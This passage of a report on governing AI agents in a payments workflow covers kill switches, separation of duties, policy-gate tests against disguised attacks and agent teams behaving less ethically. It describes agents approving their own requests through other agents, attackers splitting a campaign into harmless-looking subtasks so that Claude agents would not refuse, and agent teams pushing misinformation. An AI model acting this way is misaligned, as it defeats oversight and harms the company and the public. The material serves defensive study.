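Rotation between agents needs fewer people. Every few months, a second agent running on another supplier's model could take over for a week. It would run into the undocumented exceptions, and the company would learn whether it could switch. But if both agents' credentials work all year, the company has created a second agent that can release money. It should enable the second agent's credentials only for its week on duty, and disable the first agent's for that week. The second agent also shouldn't simply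 inherit the first one's memory, which may contain false bank details along with the useful exceptions. (Security staff also speak of rotating credentials, meaning replacing old keys with new ones. That limits how long a stolen key works but does nothing about reliance.)

### Another copy of the same model

Replacing an agent with a new instance of the same model does little more than remove the company's dependence on one running copy. The table compares this with other replacements.

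| What goes wrong | New copy, same model | Another supplier's model | Practiced staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy crashes | Helps | Helps | Help |
| The agent's memory contains errors | Helps if it starts without that memory | Helps if it starts without that memory | Help |
| A forged email fools the model | Probably no help | May help | May help |
| The supplier has an outage | No help | Helps unless both suppliers share the failed service | Help |
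| The supplier retires the model | No help | Helps | Help |
| Only the agent knows the exceptions | No help | No help | Help |

Outages show the problem most clearly. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026), a status notice from November 9, listed 14 affected services, including the Agents service. A company whose main and backup agents both relied on those services could have had trouble with both agents. Later that month, OpenAI put the uptime of ChatGPT's agent feature at 99.55%, which would mean a little over three hours of downtime in a 30-day month. The same page listed the separate Agents service at 100%, so such figures may not count periods when a service is running but returning more errors than usual.

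*ChatGPT Down?* (Ganglani, 2026) recommends software that detects a failing supplier, stops sending it requests and switches to another one. Switching automatically is risky for payments, because a backup agent may pay an invoice again if the connection fails after the bank has accepted the payment but before the first agent receives confirmation. The company can prevent this by giving every payment a unique reference that the bank accepts only once. It also needs a fallback for when neither supplier is available, such as a daily list of urgent payments that the agents can't edit, and two people with the bank access to make them.

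Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and similar firms to manage the risk of depending on a technology supplier. Before a firm signs a contract for technology that supports a critical or important function, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already has several contracts with that supplier or closely connected suppliers. By that test, buying a backup agent from the same supplier can increase the firm's dependence on that supplier.

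DORA also requires the firm to document, test and review an exit plan for such services. The plan must let the firm move the work to another supplier or in-house without disrupting its business. A manufacturer's payments agent falls outside the Act, but the manufacturer could still write an exit plan. The manufacturer would need the list of exceptions, the agent's records in a format readable by other software, and a contract that keeps the old service running during the move. It should test the plan on a real batch of invoices, because a plan written from memory will probably omit information that only the agent had.

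### Stopping an agent at short notice

An exit can take months, but a company that suspects its agent of making false payments has to stop it immediately. OpenAI has built a system to stop the models in its own research. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, reports that the system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring software sends the job's identifier to this central system. When the job next requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job is still allowed to continue and refuses the request if it isn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily cached permission checks, and OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output also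 stops if Control Room goes down. The company had reason to care about reliability because an earlier kill switch had failed in September, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

Even thirty-five seconds is long enough for an agent to do serious damage. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database and backups in nine seconds. Deciding to stop an agent can also take much longer than stopping it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set the expectation that staff would pause flagged activity unless someone showed within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

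Stopping a model's output also doesn't cancel what the agent has already set in motion. The bank may hold a queue of its payments, so the payments company should have the bank block them before it does anything else. Then the trouble moves downstream:

- The warehouse turns deliveries away because no invoice match arrives. If someone has set it to accept unmatched deliveries, it may take in goods that nobody ordered.
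- A payment that left the bank just before the halt may be missing from the ledger. It looks unpaid, and a clerk pays it again.
- The purchasing agent keeps ordering from the supplier records, including any false entries that led to the halt.

Control Room blocks everything by default when it fails, which is sensible for research, where blocking mainly causes delay. A company has to decide whether to do the same for each system that depends on its agent. It can also stop the agent partially, by blocking payments and changes to bank details while letting it enter invoices. But a company can stop only its own agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those that several organizations share. If a supplier's agent sends invoices directly to the payments agent, the company can close the connection but can't halt the supplier's agent.

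Reliance makes people slower to give the order. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the loss that a halt would prevent and *C* the cost of halting, then stopping is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

The bank's weekly limit puts *L* at $25,000. If a halt would cost the company $20,000 in stalled deliveries and late fees, the company should stop the agent only when it is more than 80% sure that something is wrong. If practiced staff could take over and reduce that cost to $2,000, the threshold would fall to 8%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an absence drill is also a safety measure. When each false alarm costs less, the company can afford more of them and can stop the agent on weaker evidence.

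Restarting needs as much care. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US guidance, covers drills, rapid shutdown, keeping evidence, and checking and strengthening containment before an agent resumes. The agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but say it may also suit companies that use them. Their definition of a control incident includes unauthorized financial transactions an agent makes on its own initiative, but excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The payments company should use the same stop procedure for both, because it won't know at first whether a prompt injection was the cause.

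### What the rules require

Few texts on withdrawing authority are binding, and most of those that are predate workplace agents. NIST's SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls, binds US federal agencies but is optional for most other organizations. Once its duties for high-risk AI systems take effect, the EU's AI Act will require that people be able to interrupt such systems, for instance with a stop button. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying suppliers.

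NIST's work on agent identity has not yet produced requirements. In the February 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE) was still asking how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE has also asked the public to help decide the project's scope in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI).

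Singapore's 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary. So are the ten principles for managing agents from a scientific meeting in Singapore that May, with contributors from 13 countries. OWASP, a security nonprofit, lists the ten main risks of agents and gives advice on each. FINOS and Microsoft also offer only advice.

| Text | Who must follow it | What it covers on taking authority back | Numbers it fixes |
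|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | Reviewing privileges, disabling inactive accounts | None; each agency chooses the interval |
| DORA and its detailed rules | EU financial firms | Access reviews, supplier concentration, tested exit plans | Reviews at least yearly, or every six months for critical or important functions |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Human power to interrupt or override | None |
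| Federal Reserve leave guidance | Nobody by law, though bank examiners may ask about it | Absence from sensitive posts | Two consecutive weeks a year |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Nobody | Shutdown, drills, checks before restarting | None |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | Limits on each agent's tools, a person accountable for each agent | None |
| Singapore meeting's principles | Nobody | Pausing, stopping and reversing actions; whether credentials outlive a session | None |
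| OWASP's top ten | Nobody | Preset caps on how far a failure can spread | None |
| FINOS | Nobody | Periodic reviews, expiring access, approval of increases | None; money thresholds are left to the firm |
| Microsoft | Nobody | Owners, reviews, re-approval, practice at disabling agents | None |

None of them sets a numerical limit on one agent's total authority. They give numbers only for how often to review access or how long a person must stay away. That is understandable, since setting a limit on total authority would first require agreement on a list of outcomes and their weights. A single limit for every organization would also be arbitrary. A limit of $25,000 a week might be recklessly high for a small charity and too low for a car manufacturer to operate.

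A company can still set its own limit on potential losses. The payments company might decide that an agent and its helpers together may put no more than $25,000 at risk in any seven days without new approval from someone else, and that every permission expires after six months unless renewed. An auditor could use the bank's records and the register to check that both rules were followed.

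## Separating duties between agents

Since the December review, the payments agent can no longer send money to a new account, and the bank limits how much it can pay out in a week. But it still enters invoices, pays them and reconciles the accounts. If a supplier bills the company for boxes that never arrived, nobody else has to look at the bill before the agent pays it. Separation of duties would add a second party who can refuse the payment. Accountants have long separated duties between people, but with agents it is harder to say what counts as a second party.

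### Barings Bank

Barings, a London bank, collapsed in February 1995 after one manager, Nick Leeson, had run its futures business in Singapore while also effectively controlling the back office, the staff who record and settle trades. His authorized job was to profit from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which his superiors considered low-risk. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarizes the official inquiry, Leeson made unauthorized bets on Japanese shares and bonds for two and a half years. He altered the details of his trades and hid the losses in secret accounts.

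At the end of 1994, Barings' draft accounts showed a profit of £102 million, but its hidden losses had passed £200 million. The bank had about £350 million of capital, so it might have survived if someone had discovered the losses then. Two months later the losses had reached £827 million, and closing out Leeson's positions brought the total to £927 million.

The missing separation of duties was only one of the failures at Barings. An internal audit identified many of the weaknesses in August 1994, but management acted too slowly or not at all. Managers also failed to ask how a low-risk business could earn so much, or why it needed so much cash. Just before the collapse, Barings had sent Singapore twice the group's capital. Lord Eatwell told the House of Lords that the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) blamed "a total management failure" as well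 as Leeson (Hansard, 1995). An independent back office could have reported the losses early, but someone in London would still have had to act.

An agent that releases payments and reconciles the accounts has both of Leeson's jobs.

### Rules that depend on history

In 1987, Clark and Wilson compared commercial and military security and named separation of duties as one of two main defenses against fraud and error. The other was to let users change data only through approved procedures. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, retells Clark and Wilson's example of a company buying goods. Someone orders the goods, someone checks the invoice against the order, someone checks the delivery against the invoice, and someone authorizes payment.

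Clark and Wilson saw separation of duties as a way to keep records accurate as well as to prevent theft. A computer can check that its records agree with each other, but it usually can't check that the boxes they list are in the warehouse. Giving the steps of a task to different people helps because one of them has to count the boxes.

The strictest version of the rule is static separation, in which nobody may ever hold two incompatible roles. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, consider it too rigid for real organizations, because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both. Dynamic separation allows someone to hold both roles but restricts how they use them. For example, a clerk could enter some invoices and pay others, but never pay one they had entered. Nash and Poland proposed a version in which nobody acts on the same record twice.

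Many systems offer a weaker control, also called separation of duties, that only stops a user from activating two incompatible roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't separate duties at all, since the user can enter an invoice, log out, log back in and pay it. The single-task ban in the payments agent's draft caps had the same flaw.

To enforce dynamic separation, software has to know who did what on each case. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, refined a way of doing this that Sandhu had first proposed in 1988. A paper form carries its own history, because everyone who handles it signs it. A database usually keeps that history elsewhere, in an audit log. Sandhu's design puts the relevant part back into the record. A new check voucher might start with this rule:

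- prepare: any clerk
- approve: any supervisor
- issue: any clerk

As people complete the steps, their names replace the roles. Once Tom has prepared the voucher and Dick has approved it, the record reads "prepare: Tom; approve: Dick; issue: any clerk". If Tom tries to issue the check, the system blocks him because his name is already in the record. He can still issue checks on vouchers that other people prepared. A supervisor can also fill in for a clerk over lunch, but can't then approve the same voucher. Sandhu considered this flexibility essential, because people work around controls that stop them from doing their jobs.

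The method doesn't work directly on records that last for years. A bank account may have hundreds of entries, and a company with a few dozen clerks can't assign a different clerk to each. Sandhu therefore lets people change an account only by processing a voucher, which has its own short history. The account still records who opened it, so the system can stop Dick from approving checks on an account he opened. Similarly, the payments company's supplier records should show who last changed the bank details, so the accounting system can stop that party from releasing the next payment.

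Simon and Zurko's history-based separation lets someone hold every permission that a task needs, provided they never perform every step on the same case. The rule can also fix the order of some steps. For example, a purchase might need two approvals, in either order, but only after someone has filled in the request.

Rules that consider only current permissions can fail even when they are strict. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders some goods. The company then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorize payments. Bob can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. A person might get this opportunity after changing jobs. An agent whose credentials expire with each task could get it several times an hour, and it would pass every check of its current permissions.

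### How many people a task needs

Li and colleagues set a minimum number of people, *k*, for a task that needs *n* permissions. No group of *k* − 1 people may together hold all *n* permissions. For purchasing goods, they suggest requiring at least three people for the four steps together and at least two for ordering and paying.

Companies more often enforce separation of duties indirectly, by declaring certain roles mutually exclusive, but this only approximates the intended rule. Suppose a purchase should require three people, and the company bans anyone from both placing orders and authorizing payments. Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. Neither violates the ban, but together they can complete all four steps without a third person.

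The company could instead forbid anyone to hold more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles. That guarantees that at least three people are involved, but it also rules out harmless arrangements, such as one person handling deliveries and invoices while a second orders and a third pays. Li and colleagues prove that when *k* is more than 2 and less than *n*, with each role counted as one of the *n*, any set of exclusion rules is either too loose or stricter than necessary.

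They are popular partly because a computer can check them quickly. Checking the goal itself can become impractical in a large organization, though it stays easy when *k* is small. A company with a dozen agents and employees in its payment process can check whether any two of them together hold all the permissions.

Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never implies holding another. That assumption fails for an agent with a command line, so the company should count everyone who can bring about each outcome, as authority separation does.

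### Incompatible duties in the payments office

The payments agent's five actions amount to four duties, because adding a supplier and changing a supplier's bank details can both redirect money. Four duties make six pairs:

| Duties | What one party could do with both | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Edit supplier records, release payments | Pay any account it chooses | Never hold both |
| Edit supplier records, reconcile | Redirect a payment and mark it as correct | Never hold both |
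| Release payments, reconcile | Hide a wrong or repeated payment | Never hold both |
| Enter invoices, release payments | Pay a bill that the company doesn't owe | Not on the same invoice |
| Edit supplier records, enter invoices | Invent a supplier and a bill from it | Not for the same supplier |
| Enter invoices, reconcile | Overlook its own mistakes | Allowed, but someone else rechecks a sample |

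The first three rows mean the company needs at least three parties. A clerk could keep the supplier records, the payments agent could enter invoices and reconcile the accounts, and the manager could release payments.

Suppose a packaging supplier sends an invoice for $4,800 in an email that also announces new bank details. The agent enters the invoice, and the accounting system records the agent's name with it. The agent can't change the bank details, so it forwards that request to the clerk. The clerk calls the supplier on the number already on file and learns that the supplier hasn't changed banks. The warehouse confirms that the boxes arrived. The accounting system checks that the manager neither entered this invoice nor edited this supplier's record, then allows the manager to pay the old account. At the end of the month, the agent compares the bank's statement with the ledger.

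If the clerk had trusted the email instead of calling, the later steps would probably have missed the forgery. The manager would have seen an account number that matched the supplier's record, and the bank statement would have matched the ledger. A second party is most useful when it checks against evidence the first party didn't supply, such as the supplier's confirmation by phone or a count of the boxes in the warehouse.

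The company needs to set a minimum number of parties for each harmful outcome as well as for the whole job. In this example, it takes three parties to hold all four duties, but only two, the clerk and the manager, to redirect the payment.

The fourth row matters when somebody fills in. If the agent is down for a day, the manager can enter urgent invoices, but somebody else then has to release those payments. If a very small company has nobody else, it can at least have an outside accountant reconcile the bank statements.

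### What counts as a second party

Simon and Zurko wrote that a company must separate duties between users, not just between principals, because one employee may have several accounts. Two accounts belonging to the same employee don't count as two parties. They propose grouping each user's accounts and applying the separation rules to the group.

Agents make this problem much worse. A company has to find, interview and pay a second employee, but it can create a second agent in seconds, and the first agent may be able to do so without asking. Chen and colleagues found that when Codex starts a helper in Ask mode, the helper has the same authority score as its parent, 0.764. If the payments agent could start a helper and have it approve a payment, the log would show two names for one party's decision.

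Two agents are separate parties only if neither can create, instruct or reconfigure the other, and no single person can do any of these things to both. An engineer who writes the prompts for both the agent that proposes payments and the agent that approves them can make any payment go through. Many companies have an administrator with this power over all their agents, so someone else should have to approve the administrator's changes.

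An agent can also approve its own request by having another agent submit it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, quotes a claim from an industry analysis that people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". For example, an agent with the right to approve payments could ask a reporting agent to submit one, and then approve it. The reporting agent would appear in the log as the requester.

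Two agents may also approve each other's work. Suppose the company replaces the clerk and the manager with agents. The records agent needs approval to change bank details, the payment agent needs approval to release money, and each gets it from the other. Neither agent approves its own requests, but together they can send the company's money anywhere. A rule against swapping approvals would stop this pair but not a circle of three, in which each agent approves the next one's requests.

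To prevent this, the accounting system can record where each request began, even if several agents passed it along. It can then link each requester to its approver and refuse any approval that would complete a loop among actions affecting the same supplier. The last approver in each chain has no approver of its own, so it should be a person or a fixed rule.

People trade favors and approvals too, but Simon and Zurko explain that separating duties discourages fraud because a thief who needs an accomplice is more likely to get caught. An agent doesn't risk its job or a prison sentence, so punishment can't be relied on to deter it. The second party therefore has to be able to stop the agent's action.

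### Jing's experiment with four roles

Jing, an independent researcher, tested a policy gate as the second party. The gate is ordinary software that runs outside the model and allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action. Jing named the four-role design after three departments of the imperial Chinese government, which respectively drafted, reviewed and carried out orders.

1. The planner drafts an action. It can submit this as an ordinary command or as a structured request, which names the type of operation and the exact files involved.
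2. The policy gate compares the action with a file of 17 rules. It can allow the action, deny it or ask for a person's approval. If the action will run a prepared file, the gate also computes a digital fingerprint of the contents.
3. The executor checks the approval and computes the fingerprint again. If the contents have changed, it refuses. Otherwise it runs the action and marks the approval as used, so that nobody can use it twice.
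4. The auditor reads the log of decisions and actions on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. It doesn't decide what runs.

Jing assumed that the agent was the adversary or that an attacker had taken it over. The agent could propose anything, but it couldn't alter the gate, the rules or the log.

The tests were 313 cases of administration on a Windows machine. They included 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 forbidden actions disguised to get past the gate. Another 31 cases involved tampering with an action after its approval or misusing the approval, and 32 involved breaking part of the system to see whether it would fail safely. Five of the disguised actions could never have run, so Jing left them out of the main success rate.

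Jing ran the cases on eight versions of the system, from one with no checks to the complete design inside a sandbox, a feature of the operating system that restricts which files an agent can change. These five show the main steps:

| Version | Disguised attacks that got through (of 117) | Tampering and misuse blocked | Ordinary tasks refused (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 115 (98.3%) | – | 0 |
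| Gate that reads commands as text | 51 (43.6%) | 2 of 27 | 0 |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) | 19 of 31 | 0 |
| Four roles, with a second fingerprint check | 36 (30.8%) | 28 of 31 | 0 |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 28 of 31 | 6 (11.1%) |

The complete system stopped 106 attacks that would have succeeded without any checks. The simple text gate accounts for 64 of these, the other parts of the four-role design for 15, and the sandbox for 27, which is three-quarters of the attacks that got past everything else. Jing concedes that the result depends heavily on the sandbox, and that quoting one figure for the whole system would give the four roles too much credit.

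The second fingerprint check raised the number of blocked tampering cases from 19 to 28 but had no effect on disguised attacks. For the payments company, the equivalent would be an approval valid only for one payment of $4,800 to one account number. If anyone changed the account after the manager approved the payment, the bank would refuse it, and nobody could reuse the approval to pay the invoice twice.

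The system refused 11.1% of ordinary tasks, but this is less serious than it sounds because the gate refused none of them. The gate allowed work in two areas of the disk, but the sandbox allowed changes in only one, so the sandbox blocked six tasks that the gate had approved. Making the two settings match should prevent most of these refusals.

The 7.7% needs more caution. Jing calculated it with a simulation of the sandbox, then ran 94 of the disguised attacks against a real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) had some effect. None of those five were attacks that the simulation expected to succeed, so the similar rates don't show that the simulation was accurate. A separate comparison gives firmer evidence that the sandbox matters. When Jing switched the sandbox off, 45 of 88 attacks went from failing to running, and none went the other way. In an earlier attempt at that comparison,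 two attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing had to restore.

The complete system wrongly allowed 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations (23.0%), a higher rate than for disguised ones. This may be partly because Jing's main results count an action as allowed when the gate asked for a person's approval, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent would approve its own request. A company with a real second party to answer those requests should have a lower rate, as long as that party rejects some of them.

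Testing also exposed four bugs that no design review had found. In one, the executor checked the description of an approved action but not its contents, and two of seven tampered versions deleted a decoy file before Jing fixed the bug. Another let an agent reuse an old approval. A third made the system refuse every request of certain kinds, which looked like strictness in the overall results.

The fourth bug would undermine any rule that depends on history. When two programs wrote to the log at once, it lost 9.66% of the entries, and with eight programs it lost 31.32%. If the payments company's log lost the entry showing who had entered an invoice, the accounting system could let the same party pay it. Jing fixed the problem by making the programs take turns, but each entry then took about four and a half times as long to write.

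The experiment began with actions that had already been proposed, so it doesn't show how often a real agent would attempt them. It also excluded collusion between agents. The results therefore apply to an agent facing a gate it can't influence, and provide little evidence about an agent checked by another agent.

### Models told to ask first

Jing also tried the simpler alternative of telling models to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. Three models received this instruction and then judged 150 of the cases five times each.

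| Checker | Disguised attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, prompt only | 53 of 59 (89.8%) | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prompt only | 56 of 59 (94.9%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra, prompt only | 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 of 30 |
| Four roles and sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 |

These results combine two kinds of behavior, because Jing counted a model that asked for approval as having let the action through, just as with the gate. GPT-6 Astra never refused anything, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its calls, as its instructions told it to do when an action was dangerous. The table therefore shows that asking gives little protection when nobody independent answers, not that the models ignored the instruction nine times in ten. The comparison with the gate is also rough, because the models were tested on only a sample of the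 cases.

The models were inconsistent even when Jing used the setting that makes their output most predictable. They gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, so an agent that gets a refusal might succeed just by asking again.

### Choosing a checker

The payments company has to decide whether a policy gate, a second model or a person should release the $4,800 payment.

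A gate is best for conditions that someone can write down in advance. It can confirm that the invoice matches an order, that the warehouse recorded the delivery, that nobody has changed the supplier's account number in the past month, and that no party appears twice in the payment's history. It applies the same rules every time, however persuasive the email, and each decision costs almost nothing. Jing reports that OWASP's 2026 security standard for AI requires a policy engine or other application software, rather than the model, to enforce such decisions. But a gate won't flag a tripling in the price of boxes unless somebody has written a rule about prices.

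A second model might detect this, because it can read the invoice and compare it with earlier ones. It can also misread the invoice or accept a false explanation in it. The models in Jing's test cost an average of $0.22 per decision, though the most expensive cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. A model reviewer may also need considerable access of its own, as Codex's does. It is safest to let the model hold up a payment but never approve one that the gate has refused. A mistaken approval then can't override the gate, and a mistaken hold only delays the payment. Jing suggests combining a model's judgment with fixed rules in a similar way, but hasn't tested it.

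A person can do things that neither kind of software usually can, such as calling the supplier or walking to the warehouse, and can be held responsible for the decision. But people who see too many requests tend to stop reading them, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. The company should therefore save the manager's attention for new suppliers, changed bank details and payments that the gate or the model has held up. If that comes to five decisions a week instead of two hundred, the manager has a reasonable chance of reading them all.

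If every condition holds, the gate could release the $4,800 payment without the manager ever seeing it. This gives the gate a lot of power, so the company has to protect it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes dividing the gate's work among three parts of the system. One part decides whether to allow an action, another issues the authorization, and a third verifies the authorization just before the action takes place. Someone who broke into the part that issues authorizations would then be unable to rewrite the rules for granting them. The proposal is a design with no experimental results.

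Duties also need to be separated among the people who maintain the software. In 1990, when companies were already replacing human approvals with programs, Sandhu proposed keeping preparation, approval and payment in three separate programs and forbidding any one programmer to modify all three. Some experts had argued that separating these steps no longer had any benefit once a program made the decision. By Sandhu's reasoning, neither the engineer who writes the payments agent's instructions nor the manager whose payments the gate holds up should be able to edit the gate's rules.

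## What changes when one agent's work is split among several

Role decomposition replaces one broad agent with several narrower ones. Instead of adding checks around its payments agent, the company could have a records agent add suppliers and change their bank details, an invoice agent enter invoices and reconcile the accounts, and a payment agent release the money.

Splitting the work should reduce the company's losses when something goes wrong. Someone who stole the invoice agent's login could falsify the books but couldn't move money. Each agent would also need less access, and the payment agent would never have to open an email from a stranger. One agent would also have a chance to catch another's mistake before money left the company.

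AuthorityLens gives the original agent, which had all five actions, a score of 1, and the three new agents scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. But the average number of principals needed stays at 1, because each action on the list still takes only one agent. The split matters for outcomes that combine actions. For example, changing a supplier's account and then paying into it now takes two agents.

Whether splitting the work limits each agent's authority depends on how the company sets the agents up. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, point out that dividing responsibilities creates an enforceable security boundary only if the parts also have separate credentials, privileges and failure domains (sets of components that fail together). For example, three agents that share one login all have the same permissions, even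 if they are assigned different tasks.

A split can also change how the agents behave, and in some experiments they behaved worse.

### The AI Organizations study

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to a single model and to teams of agents running on that model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for the company's Claude Opus 4.1 model.

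In ten of the tasks, the team was a consultancy answering a client's request for proposals. Each request was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalized. In one, a bank wanted 25% more profit from consumer lending and mentioned that its most profitable customers included poorer households and minority communities who refinanced often and paid late fees. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million over discriminatory lending of this kind. The team's managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion before writing its own proposal.

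The other two tasks were software projects, in which a project manager divided the work among coders who approved each other's changes. One team built a news recommender that had to attract views, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. Another wrote a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Seven models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, so the ethics score measures how well Claude kept to its developer's standards. The researchers scored the software by running it.

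On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the bank, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programs to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers through low-income zip codes, offering them automatic refinancing, and preparing documents to satisfy regulators.

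Refusals explained about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores, because the single agents refused more often and a refusal earns a top score. On the original scale of 1 to 7, the single agents led by 2.92 points, and by 2.27 after the researchers removed every refusal. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each of 74 proposals also scored the single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38. The model graders gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The human raters were crowdworkers, with only one for each proposal, so their scores are a check on the model graders and not an expert verdict.

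The researchers sampled 90 designs for the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents arranged in hierarchies, flat groups, hubs with spokes, and random networks. The number of agents and the connections between them had little effect on the scores, but the number of agents with prompts encouraging them to ignore ethics did matter. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, against about 0.95 for a single agent.

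### How a team loses a constraint

When a manager divides a task, each agent gets a smaller problem, and a rule about the whole task may be missing from every agent's instructions. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to search the web or project revenues usually did the work without raising any.

In one run of the news task, false stories made up 88% of the team's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. Both exceeded the 5% limit. The team's list drew 4.1 million views and the single agent's 2.7 million. One team member had promised in the documentation to minimize misinformation, but another had written ranking code that moved articles up the list if they were more likely to be false. That code would have made sense in a tool for choosing which articles to fact-check, so the team may have been confused rather than reckless,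 though readers would have received the same false stories in either case.

The payments company could lose a rule in the same way. Suppose it told its original agent to pay suppliers on time, but never to pay a disputed bill. After the split, it might tell the payment agent to pay everything due by Friday and leave the rule about disputes with the invoice agent, which doesn't make payments.

Objections also failed to stop anything. Some consultancy agents emailed ethical concerns to colleagues, who ignored the objectors and then left them out of later emails. Other agents accepted a harmful plan and added caveats. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. One agent had written a fairly balanced ranking method, but approved a colleague's script that maximized misinformation, without mentioning the conflict.

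Shen and colleagues compare this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that someone else will deal with a problem. Adding a reviewer may make this worse, because the agent that did the work can rely on the reviewer to catch problems. The researchers drew these explanations from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the scores.

Attackers can divide tasks deliberately. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group known as GTG-1002 that used Claude for cyber espionage. The group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave these to other Claude agents. Each agent saw too little of the plan to have a reason to refuse. A forger could exploit the payments company's split in much the same way, by sending the records agent a polite request to change an address and the invoice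 agent an ordinary bill.

### A newer model narrowed the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose developer had tested its safety as an agent. The table shows the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a team and a single agent running on the same model.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
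|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

In the first two settings, the ethics gap between teams and single agents nearly closed, and the teams lost most of their business advantage. In the third, Opus 4.5 raised both groups' ethics scores by 0.213, so the gap stayed the same. That gain was larger than the gap, so a team of Opus 4.5 agents still behaved better than a single Opus 4.1 agent. Averages can also hide rare failures. In two of the consultancy scenarios, Opus 4.5 teams occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

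Results varied among the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap much like Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format, so they were less effective than a single agent. The researchers also graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published standards and found differences in only some scenarios.

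The study didn't test any of today's leading models, so a company can't assume that the gap exists in its own system or that it has gone away. The researchers also chose tasks that rewarded bad conduct, and a payments office offers fewer such temptations. Unlike the payments company, they divided the work more than the authority, since the coders shared one codebase. The study therefore shows how splitting work affects agents' judgment, but provides little evidence of how well separate permissions would contain the damage.

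### Shared work, scattered facts and conflicting goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on somewhat newer models. In one experiment, each group of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but most never made it into the game, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

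The company would roughly be asking each of its three agents to keep to its own files. This works well until a decision depends on facts that different agents hold.

A second experiment tested that situation. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. To choose correctly, agents had to recognize that their private information mattered, and the others had to take it seriously. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models were correct 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

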